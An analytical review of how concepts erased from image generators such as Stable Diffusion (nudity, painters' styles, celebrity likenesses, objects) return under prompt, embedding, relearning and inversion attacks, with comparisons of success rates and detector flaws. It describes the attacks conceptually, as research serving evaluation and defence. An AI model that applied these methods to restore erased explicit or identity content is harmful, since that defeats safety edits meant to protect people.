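# How Easily Erased Nudity, Artistic Styles, Identities and Objects Return in Image Generators

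## How image generators are made to forget a concept, and how recovery is tested

Concept erasure changes a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as naked bodies, a painter's style, an actor's face or dogs. Most of the work concerns Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. Earlier safeguards were incomplete. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored explicit images, but a user who has the code can switch it off. Its developers also trained a new version, 2.0, on data from which they had removed explicit pictures, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that on 4,703 risky test prompts, version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Editing the weights of a finished model leaves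 no filter to switch off and takes far less computation than retraining. *EMMA*, a benchmark of erasure methods (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), measured 30 to 3,000 seconds per concept.

Attackers can often get an erased model, meaning a generator edited to forget a concept, to produce that concept again. Their success seems to depend on the kind of concept.

### From noise to picture

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise. During training, developers add random noise of varying strength to images, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, typically for 50 steps, removing a little of the predicted noise each time until a clean image remains. Stable Diffusion is a *latent* diffusion model, which means it does this on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. A decoder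 then turns the finished latent into pixels.

The prompt steers each denoising step. A text encoder first converts it into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. These vectors enter the denoising network through its cross-attention layers, which *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes as the link between text and image. In these layers, each region of the unfinished image supplies a query vector, while two matrices, W_k and W_v, compute a key and a value from each word's vector. The better a region's query matches a word's key, the more that word's value contributes to the region. The network's other layers do not receive the text directly, but they also carry visual knowledge. In the 2023 erasure study that tested version 2.0, the self-attention layers contributed to the features of a car whether or not the prompt contained the word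 "car".

One more ingredient matters for erasure. Write ε(x,c,t) for the noise the network predicts in the latent x at step t under the prompt c, and ε(x,t) for its prediction under an empty prompt. The difference between them is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. Generators exaggerate that pull, a technique called classifier-free guidance, and use the prediction

ε(x,t) + α[ε(x,c,t) − ε(x,t)],

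with α greater than 1, often 7.5.

### Training a model away from a concept

The best-known eraser, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), uses the same difference with its sign reversed. Gandikota and colleagues keep one frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy so that its prediction for the concept c moves towards

ε(x,t) − η[ε(x,c,t) − ε(x,t)],

where the frozen copy supplies every term and η sets the strength. The formula comes from a statement about probabilities. ESD aims at a model in which each image x has its old probability divided by P(c|x)^η, so that images the original model would readily label as c become rare. Bayes' rule turns P(c|x) into a ratio of image probabilities, and the gradients of their logarithms correspond to the noise predictions above.

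When η = 1, the new target is the same distance from the unconditional prediction as the old conditional prediction was, but on the opposite side. If the unconditional prediction doesn't change, guidance then multiplies this reversed difference by α, so a prompt that names the concept steers the image away from that concept. The method needs only the concept's name and 1,000 training steps on images that the model generates itself.

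The training target constrains the prediction for only one condition, c. It has no term for synonyms, descriptions that avoid the concept's name, or input vectors that correspond to no word, and it does not require the unconditional prediction to change. Training leaves the text encoder and decoder unchanged. Other prompts lose the concept only to the extent that they rely on the weights that training changed.

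ESD comes in two versions that train different weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends heavily on the words in the prompt. ESD-u trains the remaining layers and acts more globally. The inventors recommend ESD-x for styles because erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed some of his traits from other painters' styles. They recommend ESD-u for nudity, which often appears under prompts that do not mention it. They also used ESD-u for objects, so comparing their results for styles and objects also means comparing two different edits.

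Raising the erasure strength η from 1 to 10 made ESD-u remove 92% of nudity cases instead of 83%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

### The other erasers

Five more methods appear repeatedly in the recovery tests. FMN (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Forget-Me-Not*, 2023) trains the denoising network until the cross-attention given to the concept's words shrinks towards zero. UCE, from the paper on unified concept editing, solves directly, without training, for new matrices W_k and W_v that give the concept's text the keys and values of some other text ("art" for a painter, the empty prompt for nudity) while preserving a list of other concepts. AC (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2023), which Wei and colleagues abbreviate as CA, trains the model to treat the concept as a broader "anchor", so that a request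 for Grumpy Cat, a famous pet, produces an ordinary cat. MACE (Lu, Wang and colleagues, *MACE*, 2024) first edits W_k and W_v so that neighbouring words in the prompt no longer carry traces of the concept, then trains a small add-on module for each concept and merges up to 100 of these modules. AdvUnlearn (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, 2024) alternates between searching for a prompt that brings the concept back and training against that prompt. It changes the text encoder, whereas the other four methods change the denoising network.

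Researchers have kept using both these methods and the model they edit in their tests. *VisualErase* (October 2026) still runs its experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compares its method with all six. This makes results from different years easier to compare, but it also means that most of the evidence describes a generator from 2022.

### Four kinds of concept

Nudity means exposed body parts in an image, regardless of whose body it is or the setting. It is narrower than the "not safe for work" category in many benchmarks. Wei and colleagues, for example, divide that category into seven classes, including self-harm and hate.

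An artistic style is the set of features common to the works of a named artist or movement, such as brushwork, palette and line, regardless of what the picture shows. A likeness is the recognisable appearance of a particular real person. A concrete object is a category of physical thing with many interchangeable members, such as churches, parachutes or dogs. For their object category, Wei and colleagues used 79 everyday classes from COCO, a standard image dataset. They left out its "person" class, partly to avoid confusing object removal with identity removal.

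Every pair of kinds has borderline cases. A performer known for a mask or costume falls between likeness and object, because the costume alone can bring the person to mind but a celebrity detector relies on the face. Grumpy Cat and the film robot R2D2, which Kumari and colleagues erased as "instances", are also hard to place because each is a single individual but not a human one. A logo falls between object and style because it has a fixed shape but exists only as a design on other things. The benchmark that accompanies FMN groups brands with dog breeds and entertainment franchises under identity, whereas Wei and colleagues gave logos their own domain.

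Style and object overlap when a painter has favourite subjects. One description of Van Gogh in Wei and colleagues' test set lists starry nights, sunflowers and cypress trees alongside the brushwork, and a model could produce the sunflowers without the brushwork. A self-portrait combines style and likeness, because the painter's name then refers to both a way of painting and a face. Nudity overlaps with all three other categories, since a marble nude is an object, a painted nude has a style, and a fake nude of an actor is a likeness. In practice, a case's category depends on what the researchers told the eraser to remove and which detector they ran afterwards.

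### Three kinds of attack

The mildest test is a descriptive prompt, which describes the concept without naming it. It involves no attack and requires only a text box. Wei and colleagues had a chatbot write such prompts for every concept in their benchmark, because many erasers work mainly on the link between a concept and its name.

A prompt attack is a search for input text that makes the erased model produce the concept. The attacker can change only the text. In the standard version, the attacker has more access than an ordinary user: *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker can read all the weights of the erased model while searching. The paper's attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, adds only three to five tokens (words or pieces of words) to the original prompt. The result is plain text that someone without access to the weights could type.

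In an embedding attack, the input need not be text. The attacker uses example images to learn a new input vector that represents the erased concept. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) write that the attacker needs the erased model's weights and components, knowledge of the erasure method, a moderate amount of computing power and some pictures of the concept, which can come from a web image search. They do not allow the attacker to alter the weights.

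A relearning attack trains the erased model further until the concept returns, so it assumes the attacker has full control of a downloaded copy. Pham and colleagues set it aside as trivial for anyone with enough example images. Some defences try to make relearning harder. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one, IMMA, which adjusts the weights in advance so that later fine-tuning is less effective.

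A model can pass one of these attacks and fail another because they test different things. A prompt attack tests whether any text near the original prompt still produces the concept, which is what matters to a company that offers its model only through a text box. An embedding attack tests whether the model can still generate the concept given the right input, even if that input can't be expressed in words. According to *SuMa* (2025), AdvUnlearn resists prompt attacks but not embedding attacks, because the adversarial text it trains against does not fully represent the concept.

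The embedding attack has its own weakness, because a vector learned from pictures might teach the model something new. Pham and colleagues checked for this by comparing concepts well represented in Stable Diffusion's training data with concepts probably absent from it, and by training two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without one of the digits. In both experiments, the attack worked significantly worse for concepts the model had not been trained on. A successful embedding attack is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that the concept survived the edit.

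The risk that a test teaches the model a concept instead of recovering it is much greater with relearning, since fine-tuning can give a generator a concept it never had. Successful relearning is therefore weak evidence that the concept survived erasure. It is more informative to measure how much less training the erased model needs than a model that never knew the concept.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, suggest a reason why the answers differ. Some erasure methods may only steer the prompt away from the concept, so the model can still draw it when guided there in another way. Others may make the model unlikely to produce the concept at all, which does more damage to related concepts. Their evidence puts ESD and UCE in the first group. They also test erased models without searching for inputs that bring the concept back, for instance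 by giving the model a picture of the concept with part masked out and letting it fill the gap.

### What counts as success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which a detector finds the erased concept in the output. The pre-attack rate is the same share for the original prompts, with no attack. Zhang and colleagues, who set the convention with UnlearnDiffAtk, include in the ASR every prompt that already worked without an attack. The attack's own contribution is therefore the ASR minus the pre-attack rate, which can be a large part of the total. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an ASR of 76% for nudity erased with ESD, of which about 20 percentage points were already present before the attack.

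Papers use different names for these measures. *VisualErase* reports a pre-attack rate alongside the ASR but calls it "concept accuracy" under standard prompts. Wei and colleagues report the complement, the share of images without the concept, so higher is better. Each kind of concept also has its own detector, so a 60% rate for churches is hard to compare with a 60% rate for nudity.

A common belief is that erased nudity returns easily and erased objects stay gone. This seems intuitive because nudity has many names and can appear unrequested, whereas a parachute is a single, well-defined object. The ESD paper and Pham and colleagues' paper also encourage this belief by describing many objects as "cleanly" removed, and the figures look decisive. In Pham and colleagues' tests on ten object classes, a classifier recognised the requested object in 77.9% of images from the original model and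 in 0.2% after ESD.

But those rates were measured before any attack. Much of nudity's reputation comes from scores under attack, such as those Zhang and colleagues use to argue for AdvUnlearn. The belief therefore rests on comparing objects before an attack with nudity after one.

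## Why success rates for different kinds of concept are not on one scale

Running the same attack on both nudity and objects would avoid unfairly comparing a rate measured before an attack with one measured after, but the two success rates would still measure different things. Their ranking can reverse because some detectors are much less strict than others, or because the test prompts differ in how often they produce the concept in an unedited model.

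### A different detector for each kind

Researchers usually detect artistic styles with a general image classifier fine-tuned on WikiArt, a large collection of labelled paintings. It assigns one of 129 labels to every image, even a photograph. Under the top-1 rule, a recovery counts only when the erased painter is the highest-ranked label, so an image with Van Gogh's brushwork fails if the classifier ranks Gauguin slightly higher. The top-3 rule also counts a recovery when the erased painter ranks second or third.

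*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports both top-1 and top-3 success rates for Flux, a newer family of generators that learn a more direct path from noise to image, called a rectified flow. When the prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk was run on a model from which AC had removed Van Gogh, the success rate was 24% at top-1 and 60% at top-3. For Picasso, removed with an eraser designed for Flux, the rates were 10% and 62%. Even without an attack, the original prompts recovered Picasso after removal with AC in 18% of cases at top-3, compared with 0% at top-1.

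To detect likenesses, many papers use the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which compares faces with those of 2,300 celebrities. The erased person normally has to be the first match. This rule is strict, because a picture that shows the person from behind or with a blurred face does not count, even if the hair and costume make the identity obvious. Jiang and colleagues built a more lenient detector by training a small network on 5,000 Flux-generated pictures of only 100 celebrities and characters, so it had far fewer names to confuse. They also left out people whom Flux could not draw faithfully.

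Studies commonly use at least two detectors for objects. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, picks one of 1,000 labels for the whole picture. Many of those labels are very specific, which lowers the rate when the classifier picks a similar label instead, and raises it when the erased class is the nearest label for something else. The second problem occurred in *VisualErase*, where the classifier often labelled fishing scenes, blurred shapes and fish in general as tench, a freshwater fish. The paper therefore gives only example pictures for tench, with no recovery rate. The other common detector, ML-Decoder, can report several of the everyday COCO categories at once, so a cat in the corner of a kitchen scene still counts.

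NudeNet, the standard nudity detector, searches an image for body parts and gives each one it finds a confidence score. Researchers choose the cut-off score and decide which parts count as nudity. They may count any exposed part or only explicit anatomy, and a 2026 study of relearning attacks scores nudity both ways.

Using the same detector for every kind of concept does not by itself make success rates comparable, because the number of candidate answers can differ. In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) use Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the detector throughout. They add noise to an image, have the model predict that noise under each candidate caption, and choose the caption with the smallest prediction error. An erased style or object competes with about 50 alternatives, whereas nudity is one of four classes, plus an empty caption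 that they add in every case. Random guessing would therefore be right about 2% of the time for a painter and 20% of the time for nudity. These are not the detector's actual error rates, since real errors are not random, but it is easier to come first among five candidates than among 51.

Papers also count attempts differently. Beerens and colleagues count each generated image separately. For UnlearnDiffAtk and two other attacks, *VisualErase* counts a test case as a success if either the ordinary output or the attacked output shows the concept, which gives a higher rate than counting only one of the two outputs.

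### What NudeNet mistakes for nudity

A distorted picture can count as a recovery of nudity but as a failure to recover a car. Jiang and colleagues set NudeNet's cut-off at 0.6 and warn that an image can pass it without showing an exposed body. UnlearnDiffAtk often made Flux produce collapsed or distorted pictures, and NudeNet still labelled many of them as nude, which inflated the attack's measured success. For everyday objects, colours and relationships such as hugging, Jiang and colleagues note that classifiers had difficulty recognising anything in the corrupted images.

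*VisualErase* tested its own edit for removing nudity against the UnlearnDiffAtk attack. NudeNet marked 36 of 118 cases as nude, but a stricter check found recognisable explicit anatomy in none of them. The false alarms included censor-like blur, men's bare torsos, covered people, skin-like textures, armour and puppets.

The stricter check counts only visibly recognisable female breasts or nipples, genitalia, anus and bare buttocks. It combines NudeNet with LlavaGuard, a model that answers questions about whether an image is safe. LlavaGuard must score "yes" above "no" by a fixed margin on two questions, one about recognisable anatomy and one about whether the whole picture is a nude. In addition, either the anatomy margin must be especially large or NudeNet's confidence must reach 0.70.

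The same attacked models score very differently under the two rules:

| Model under UnlearnDiffAtk | NudeNet alone, cut-off 0.45 | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 39.8% |
| FMN | 97.9% | 38.7% |
| MACE | 81.7% | 7.7% |
| UCE | 78.9% | 7.7% |
| ESD | 76.1% | 5.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% |

Dividing by the unerased model's score does not put different concepts on one scale, because the result still depends on the detector. Under attack, ESD keeps 76% of the unerased model's nudity score with NudeNet and 14% with the stricter check. The same attack recovers Van Gogh's style from ESD in 32% of cases, so nudity looks much easier to recover than this style with NudeNet and much harder with the stricter check.

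The stricter check has weaknesses too. The researchers chose its thresholds on 83 labelled images, and on those same images it made no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity. That is a recall of 79%, but with so few positive images the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 94%. The check also favours the paper's own method, whose score under this attack falls from 30.5% to zero. Still, missed cases can't explain most of the gap, because even at a recall of 55%, ESD's true rate would be only about 10%, far below 76%. Unless the check performs much worse on new images than on those used to tune it, a good part of the reported recovery of erased nudity consists of pictures that few people would call nude.

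### The same rate from different starting points

Even with perfect detectors, success rates for different kinds of concept would be hard to compare because their base rates differ. A base rate is the share of images that show the concept when the unerased model gets the same prompts. EMMA, the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, shows how much this matters because it uses the same design for every kind of concept and also reports results for the unerased models.

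The study by Wei and colleagues covers 206 concepts in five domains: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artistic styles, 30 company logos and 7 categories of not-safe-for-work (NSFW) content. They tested ESD, UCE, MACE, AC and FMN. The first four edit Stable Diffusion 1.4, but FMN edits version 2.1, so its results need a separate base rate.

The prompts come in five forms. Two contain the concept's name, either in a plain template such as "a photo of" the person or fused with another word, as in "cutecat". The other three avoid the name, using synonyms, short descriptions or long descriptions. Celebrities and painters have no synonym prompts because their names have no synonyms. Each concept has five short and five long descriptions, and the model generates 30 images per prompt. To check 94 of the descriptions, Wei and colleagues asked four native English speakers to choose the concept each one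 described from five options. They chose correctly 91% of the time for short descriptions and 93% for long ones. They were right 100% of the time for objects, but only 80% for styles.

Long descriptions produced objects in 76.8% of images from the unerased model and 29.5% after MACE removed the concepts. For NSFW content, the rate fell from 39.4% to 34.5%. MACE had therefore suppressed most of the objects but very little of the NSFW content, although the rates after erasure were similar.

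The *surviving share* makes this visible. It is the erased model's rate divided by the base rate:

surviving share = rate in the erased model ÷ rate in the unerased model.

The share of a concept that survives an edit is the rate at which prompts produce it after the edit, divided by the rate before. A share of 0% means that the edit stopped the prompts from producing the concept at all, and 100% means that it made no difference. The rates below are 100 minus EMMA's published scores. The share is 29.5 ÷ 76.8, or about 38%, for objects and 34.5 ÷ 39.4, or about 88%, for NSFW content.

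| Domain | Named: unerased | Named: MACE | Surviving share | Long description: unerased | Long description: MACE | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 76.8% | 29.5% | 38% |
| Celebrities | 89.7% | 2.7% | 3% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 32% |
| Styles | 67.8% | 3.6% | 5% | 10.9% | 6.9% | 63% |
| Logos | 42.7% | 10.2% | 24% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 66% |
| NSFW | 52.9% | 18.6% | 35% | 39.4% | 34.5% | 88% |

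Comparing each rate with the unerased model's rate changes the result most for styles. With long descriptions, the model produced the right style in 6.9% of images after erasure with MACE and 10.9% before it, so almost two thirds of the original success rate remained. By this measure, styles resisted erasure more than objects did, even though their raw rate after erasure was far lower than the 29.5% for objects.

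Celebrities have an even lower base rate. Given a long description of a famous person's looks and career, the model drew that person in only 7.5% of images before erasure, although human readers identified the right celebrity 93% of the time. The descriptions gave the generator too little to draw the face. The rate of 2.4% after erasure is therefore weak evidence that MACE had any effect on how the model responds to these prompts. Prompts that name the celebrity are much more informative, because the same model's rate on them fell from 89.7% before erasure to 2.7% after.

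The surviving shares for the other three methods that edit version 1.4 show how much the ranking depends on the erasure method. In each cell, the first figure is for named prompts and the second is for long descriptions.

| Domain | ESD | UCE | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 11% / 50% | 18% / 34% | 89% / 103% |
| Celebrities | 4% / 28% | 0.3% / 4% | 32% / 144% |
| Styles | 3% / 41% | 7% / 55% | 20% / 80% |
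| Logos | 23% / 68% | 15% / 73% | 64% / 111% |
| NSFW | 37% / 74% | 71% / 85% | 77% / 86% |

With MACE, the share that remains after erasure is smaller for named objects than for any other domain. With ESD and UCE, it is larger for objects than for celebrities or styles, and AC barely removes objects. FMN doesn't remove them, as its edited model drew the named object in 94.2% of images, slightly more than the 92.7% for its unerased version. Part of MACE's advantage may come from the replacement concept. Wei and colleagues had MACE replace each object with "sky", which is unrelated to the object, while UCE replaced a cat with "animal", and a request for an animal can still produce a cat.

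After erasure with MACE, ESD or UCE, NSFW content still appears in the largest share of images under both kinds of prompt. This is limited evidence about nudity, because sexual content is only one of the domain's seven categories, which also include violence and harassment. The published score averages over all seven, so the 88% could reflect thorough removal of sexual content and almost no effect on harassment. One of the detectors, Q16, flags inappropriate images in general, so it might still count a picture after the edit has removed the targeted category. The figure also rests on only 35 prompts, with five long descriptions per category.

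An erased concept may also appear in few images because erasure damaged the model more generally. After ESD removed one painter's style, the model reproduced the styles of other, randomly chosen painters in 31.3% of images and those of similar painters in 20.0%, compared with 67.5% and 68.7% for the unerased model. Some of ESD's success with styles therefore seems to come from making the model worse at styles in general. The damage was smaller for objects, where the rates for random and similar alternatives fell from about 94% to 87.8% and 74.6%. MACE did less damage to other styles than ESD, with rates of 62.4% for random painters and 58.1% for similar ones.

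### False alarms and missed concepts

The surviving share is accurate only if both rates measure the concept itself. Every detector sometimes finds a concept that isn't there, so the measured rate can stay above zero even when the concept is gone. Some shares in the table above exceed 100%, which is hard to explain without such errors. With long descriptions of celebrities, AC appears to raise the rate from 7.5% to 10.8%, and FMN from 9.9% to 13.9%. Erasing a person from a model should hardly make that person appear more often, so differences of three or four points in this part of EMMA probably mean very little.

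*VisualErase* provides direct evidence of false alarms. After the paper's edit to remove Taylor Swift, the GIPHY detector identified her in 4% to 8% of cases under three attacks, eight images in all. The paper reproduces all eight and finds her recognisable in none. A false-alarm rate that high would roughly equal EMMA's entire base rate for described celebrities.

If the detector raises a false alarm on a fraction f of images without the concept, a better estimate of the surviving share subtracts f from both rates:

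corrected share = (erased rate − f) ÷ (base rate − f).

Suppose f is 2 percentage points. MACE's share for described celebrities then falls from 32% to about 7%, because 2.4% was barely above the floor. Its share for NSFW content falls only from 88% to 87%. The same floor therefore distorts the comparison most for concepts with low base rates. The true floors are unknown and probably differ between detectors. Given how NudeNet behaves, the floor for NSFW content could be much higher than 2 points, but even at 20 points the share would be about 75%.

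The correction also assumes that the detector recognises the concept equally well in pictures from both models, which looks doubtful for objects. Wei and colleagues listed the objects in samples of images by hand and compared their lists with ML-Decoder's. They scored agreement as the number of objects on both lists divided by the number on either. The score was 0.97 for the unerased model but only 0.65 to 0.70 after erasure with MACE, UCE or ESD. Two alternative detectors did worse, with averages of 0.51 and 0.37.

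That drop overstates the problem somewhat. The unerased model's pictures all came from prompts that named the object, but some of the erased models' pictures came from descriptive prompts, which tend to give busier or vaguer scenes. The score also covers every COCO object in the picture, so a missed chair lowers it even when the detector is right about the erased cat. Still, the object rates are least reliable for the erased models, and the overlap score does not show whether those rates are too high or too low.

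### Pictures that are easy to rebuild

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) used inversion, rather than a search for prompts, to try to measure what an erased model retains. They started with an existing picture of the erased concept, such as a photograph of a church, and its caption. They then ran the erased model's denoising process backwards to find a starting noise from which the model redraws that picture. They tested nine erasers and six concepts, though not in every combination.

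They judge the result in two ways. One is how closely the redrawn picture matches the original, measured as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² ÷ MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two pictures and MAX is the largest possible pixel value. The unit is the decibel, and an increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. Rusanovsky and colleagues treat 25 decibels or more as high quality. The other is how typical the starting noise is, because a picture that needs very unusual noise would almost never appear by chance.

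All the erased models could redraw the pictures well. The scores also seem to rank the concepts, with nudity at the top and Van Gogh at the bottom, which could suggest that erased models remember nudity best. The results for the unerased model rule that reading out:

| Concept | PSNR, unerased | PSNR, ESD | Detector finds concept, unerased | Detector finds concept, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.2 dB | 34.2 dB | 100% | 100% |
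| Parachute | 32.5 dB | 32.5 dB | 96% | 98% |
| Tench | 31.4 dB | 31.4 dB | 78% | 78% |
| Garbage truck | 29.0 dB | 28.9 dB | 82% | 84% |
| Church | 28.7 dB | 28.8 dB | 96% | 96% |
| Van Gogh | 27.6 dB | 27.3 dB | 88% | 88% |

The original model, with nothing erased, produces the same ranking. Nudity and Van Gogh differ by 6.6 decibels, a four- to fivefold difference in squared error, while ESD changes no concept's score by more than about 0.3 decibels. Rusanovsky and colleagues attribute the ranking to texture. Skin is smooth, and a parachute usually hangs against a plain sky, so both are easy to reproduce pixel by pixel. Brickwork and brushstrokes contain fine detail that inversion loses.

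The detector finds a tench in only 78% of the pictures that the unerased model redraws, against 100% for nudity, so an attack on tench would look weaker than one on nudity even if both worked equally well. Dividing ESD's rate by the unerased model's gives a value close to 100% for all six concepts, which removes the apparent differences between kinds of concept.

The measure of typical noise has the same flaw. It compares the starting noise of pictures of the concept with that of ordinary photographs. A score of 1 means the two are equally typical, and a higher score means the concept is harder to reach. The unerased model already scores 2.17 for parachutes and 0.52 for tench, so most of the difference between ESD's scores of 2.43 and 0.42 does not come from erasure.

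Rusanovsky and colleagues then searched for different starting noises that produce the same picture. For each of five pictures per concept, they found at least ten that were far apart. They argue that complete erasure may be intractable, because an erasure method would have to block a huge number of starting noises for every picture.

Inversion may be too powerful to support that conclusion. The researcher supplies a finished picture that already contains the concept, and a generator that can draw many kinds of scene might reproduce it even if it has retained nothing about churches. Rusanovsky and colleagues partly tested this by cutting a church photograph into small squares, shuffling them and inverting the result. The model redrew the scrambled picture at only 15 decibels, compared with about 26 for the intact photograph, so inversion doesn't work equally well on every image. But a scrambled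 photograph, unlike one of a church, doesn't resemble any natural image. A fairer control would be a generator trained without any churches, like the handwritten-digit model that Pham and colleagues trained without one of the digits. The inversion study has no such control, so its high scores could reflect either a surviving concept or a general ability to draw.

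## What happens when one attack is run on every kind of concept

A fair ranking of concepts would hold the attack, the eraser and the generator fixed and change only the concept. Three studies come close to this, one for each family of attack. Two date from 2023 and test the earliest erasers, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they are mainly of historical interest, although later papers still repeat their figures. The third appeared in September 2026 and also covers Flux. In each study, the researchers also changed other things, such as the prompts, the number of example pictures or the detector. Some of these changes are large enough to alter the ranking.

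### A prompt attack on nudity, Van Gogh and four objects

Zhang and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk, their prompt attack, on nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects. The attacker needs a picture of the concept, but not the original model or a separate classifier. The attack takes 26 to 39 minutes per prompt on one graphics card.

The researchers tested nudity with 142 prompts from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a test set whose prompts often lead to harmful pictures without asking for them. For Van Gogh, they used 50 prompts for paintings in his style. For objects, they chose churches, parachutes, tench and garbage trucks because these classes are easy to tell apart. The language model GPT-4 wrote 50 prompts for each object, and the researchers checked that the unedited image generator could draw the object from them.

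| Concept | ESD, no attack | ESD, under attack | Gain in points | FMN, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 20.4% | 76.1% | 55.6 | 97.9% |
| Van Gogh, top-1 | 2% | 32% | 30 | 56% |
| Van Gogh, top-3 | 16% | 76% | 60 | 90% |
| Church | 14% | 60% | 46 | 96% |
| Parachute | 4% | 54% | 50 | 100% |
| Tench | 2% | 36% | 34 | 100% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 24% | 22 | 98% |

Against ESD, nudity has the highest final rate, by a hair. By gain, Van Gogh comes first, provided that the classifier only has to rank him among its top three painters. One can also ask how many of the prompts that failed at first worked once the attacker had changed them:

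share of failed prompts recovered = (rate under attack − pre-attack rate) ÷ (100% − pre-attack rate).

The figure is 70% for nudity and 71% for Van Gogh at top-3, then 53% for churches, 52% for parachutes, 35% for tench, 31% for Van Gogh at top-1 and 22% for garbage trucks. Van Gogh's style is therefore about as easy to recover as nudity under the detector's top-3 rule, but one of the hardest concepts in the set under its top-1 rule.

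Nudity's final rate is higher than the objects' partly because more of its prompts worked before any attack. With ESD, 20% of the nudity prompts still produced nudity, while only 2% of the tench prompts produced a tench. The difference may come from the prompts' wording, since ESD trains on the concept's name, which the Van Gogh and object prompts contain, whereas many I2P prompts never mention nudity.

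The attacker also added five tokens to the nudity prompts instead of three, because the I2P prompts tend to be longer. The extra tokens made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of tokens added for nudity, the success rate stayed between 71% and 76%. It was 71% with three tokens, which would still put nudity ahead of every object.

When Zhang and colleagues added random words instead of searching for effective ones, for the same 40 steps, ESD's nudity rate rose from 20.4% to 57.8%. About two thirds of the attack's gain therefore required no search. Over many tries, a concept that sometimes appears by accident will probably appear eventually, and a detector is much more likely to find bare skin by accident than a garbage truck. They ran this control only for nudity, so nobody can subtract the same effect from the other rows.

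Results vary widely between objects. The success rates for churches and garbage trucks differ by 36 points, compared with 16 points for nudity and churches. With 50 prompts per object, each rate has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so the order of tench and garbage trucks could be chance, but the gap between churches and garbage trucks is too wide to be chance. Zhang and colleagues also ran another prompt attack, P4D, for comparison, and it gave much the same order against ESD: 70% for nudity, 56% for churches, 48% for parachutes, 28% for tench and 20% for garbage trucks. P4D recovered Van Gogh's style in 30% of cases at top-1 and 78% at top-3, so the style's rate was higher than nudity's under the lenient top-3 rule.

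The order of the concepts under ESD disappears when FMN is the eraser. All four objects return in 96% to 100% of cases, level with nudity, and Van Gogh becomes the hardest concept to bring back under either rule. Most of these rates are so close to the maximum that the small differences between them mean nothing. FMN had also erased the objects much less thoroughly, since the original prompts still produced them in 40% to 52% of cases. Switching from ESD to FMN raises the garbage truck's return rate from 24% to 98%, and this 74-point difference is larger than the gap between any two concepts under either eraser.

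For Van Gogh, Zhang and colleagues also attacked AC and UCE. The top-1 rates were 77% for AC and 94% for UCE, compared with 32% for ESD. Most of UCE's 94% is due to weak erasure rather than a strong attack, because the style still appeared in 62% of pictures before the attack.

I2P also covers violence and illegal activity, which Zhang and colleagues tested with 756 and 727 prompts. The attack succeeded against ESD in 81% of cases for violence and 85% for illegal activity, so nudity was the hardest of the three categories to recover. Nudity was the easiest to recover against FMN, at 98% compared with 84% for violence and 87% for illegal activity. Part of the difference between categories may come from the detectors, because Zhang and colleagues used NudeNet to check the nudity pictures and Q16 to check the rest.

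In 2026, Li and colleagues reported the same two figures for nudity and ESD, 20.42% and 76.05%. They either reused the earlier results or repeated the test with the same model, prompts and random seeds, so their paper adds no independent support.

### An embedding attack on objects, people, styles and nudity

Pham and colleagues ran an embedding attack called Concept Inversion against seven erasure methods: ESD, FMN, UCE, AC, Selective Amnesia, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. Selective Amnesia retrains the model to draw something else under the concept's name while protecting the weights that matter most for other concepts. Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion steer each picture away from the concept during generation, without changing the weights.

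The objects were the ten classes of Imagenette, a small and easy subset of ImageNet, and the likenesses were of two actors, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. Averaged over the seven methods, the attack raised the rate for objects from 9.9% to 57.9%, compared with 77.9% for the unedited model. It raised the rate for the two actors from 8.2% to 65.6%, compared with 90.9% for the unedited model. Dividing the rates under attack by the unedited model's rates gives surviving shares of 74% for objects and 72% for likenesses, which are nearly equal.

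The text of the first version gives an average of 67.1% for the actors' likenesses instead of 65.6%, because it counts only four of the methods. The average for objects in the same passage covers all seven. Pham and colleagues removed this inconsistency in the 2024 conference version, whose main text discusses only those four methods (ESD, UCE, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion). Its averages under attack are 68.8% for objects and 67.1% for likenesses. The surviving shares become 88% and 74%, which makes objects seem much easier to recover than likenesses, although there are no new measurements.

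Two of those four methods never change the model's weights, so they are a poor basis for judging concept erasure. Across the five methods that do edit weights, the average share is higher for likenesses (69%) than for objects (64%).

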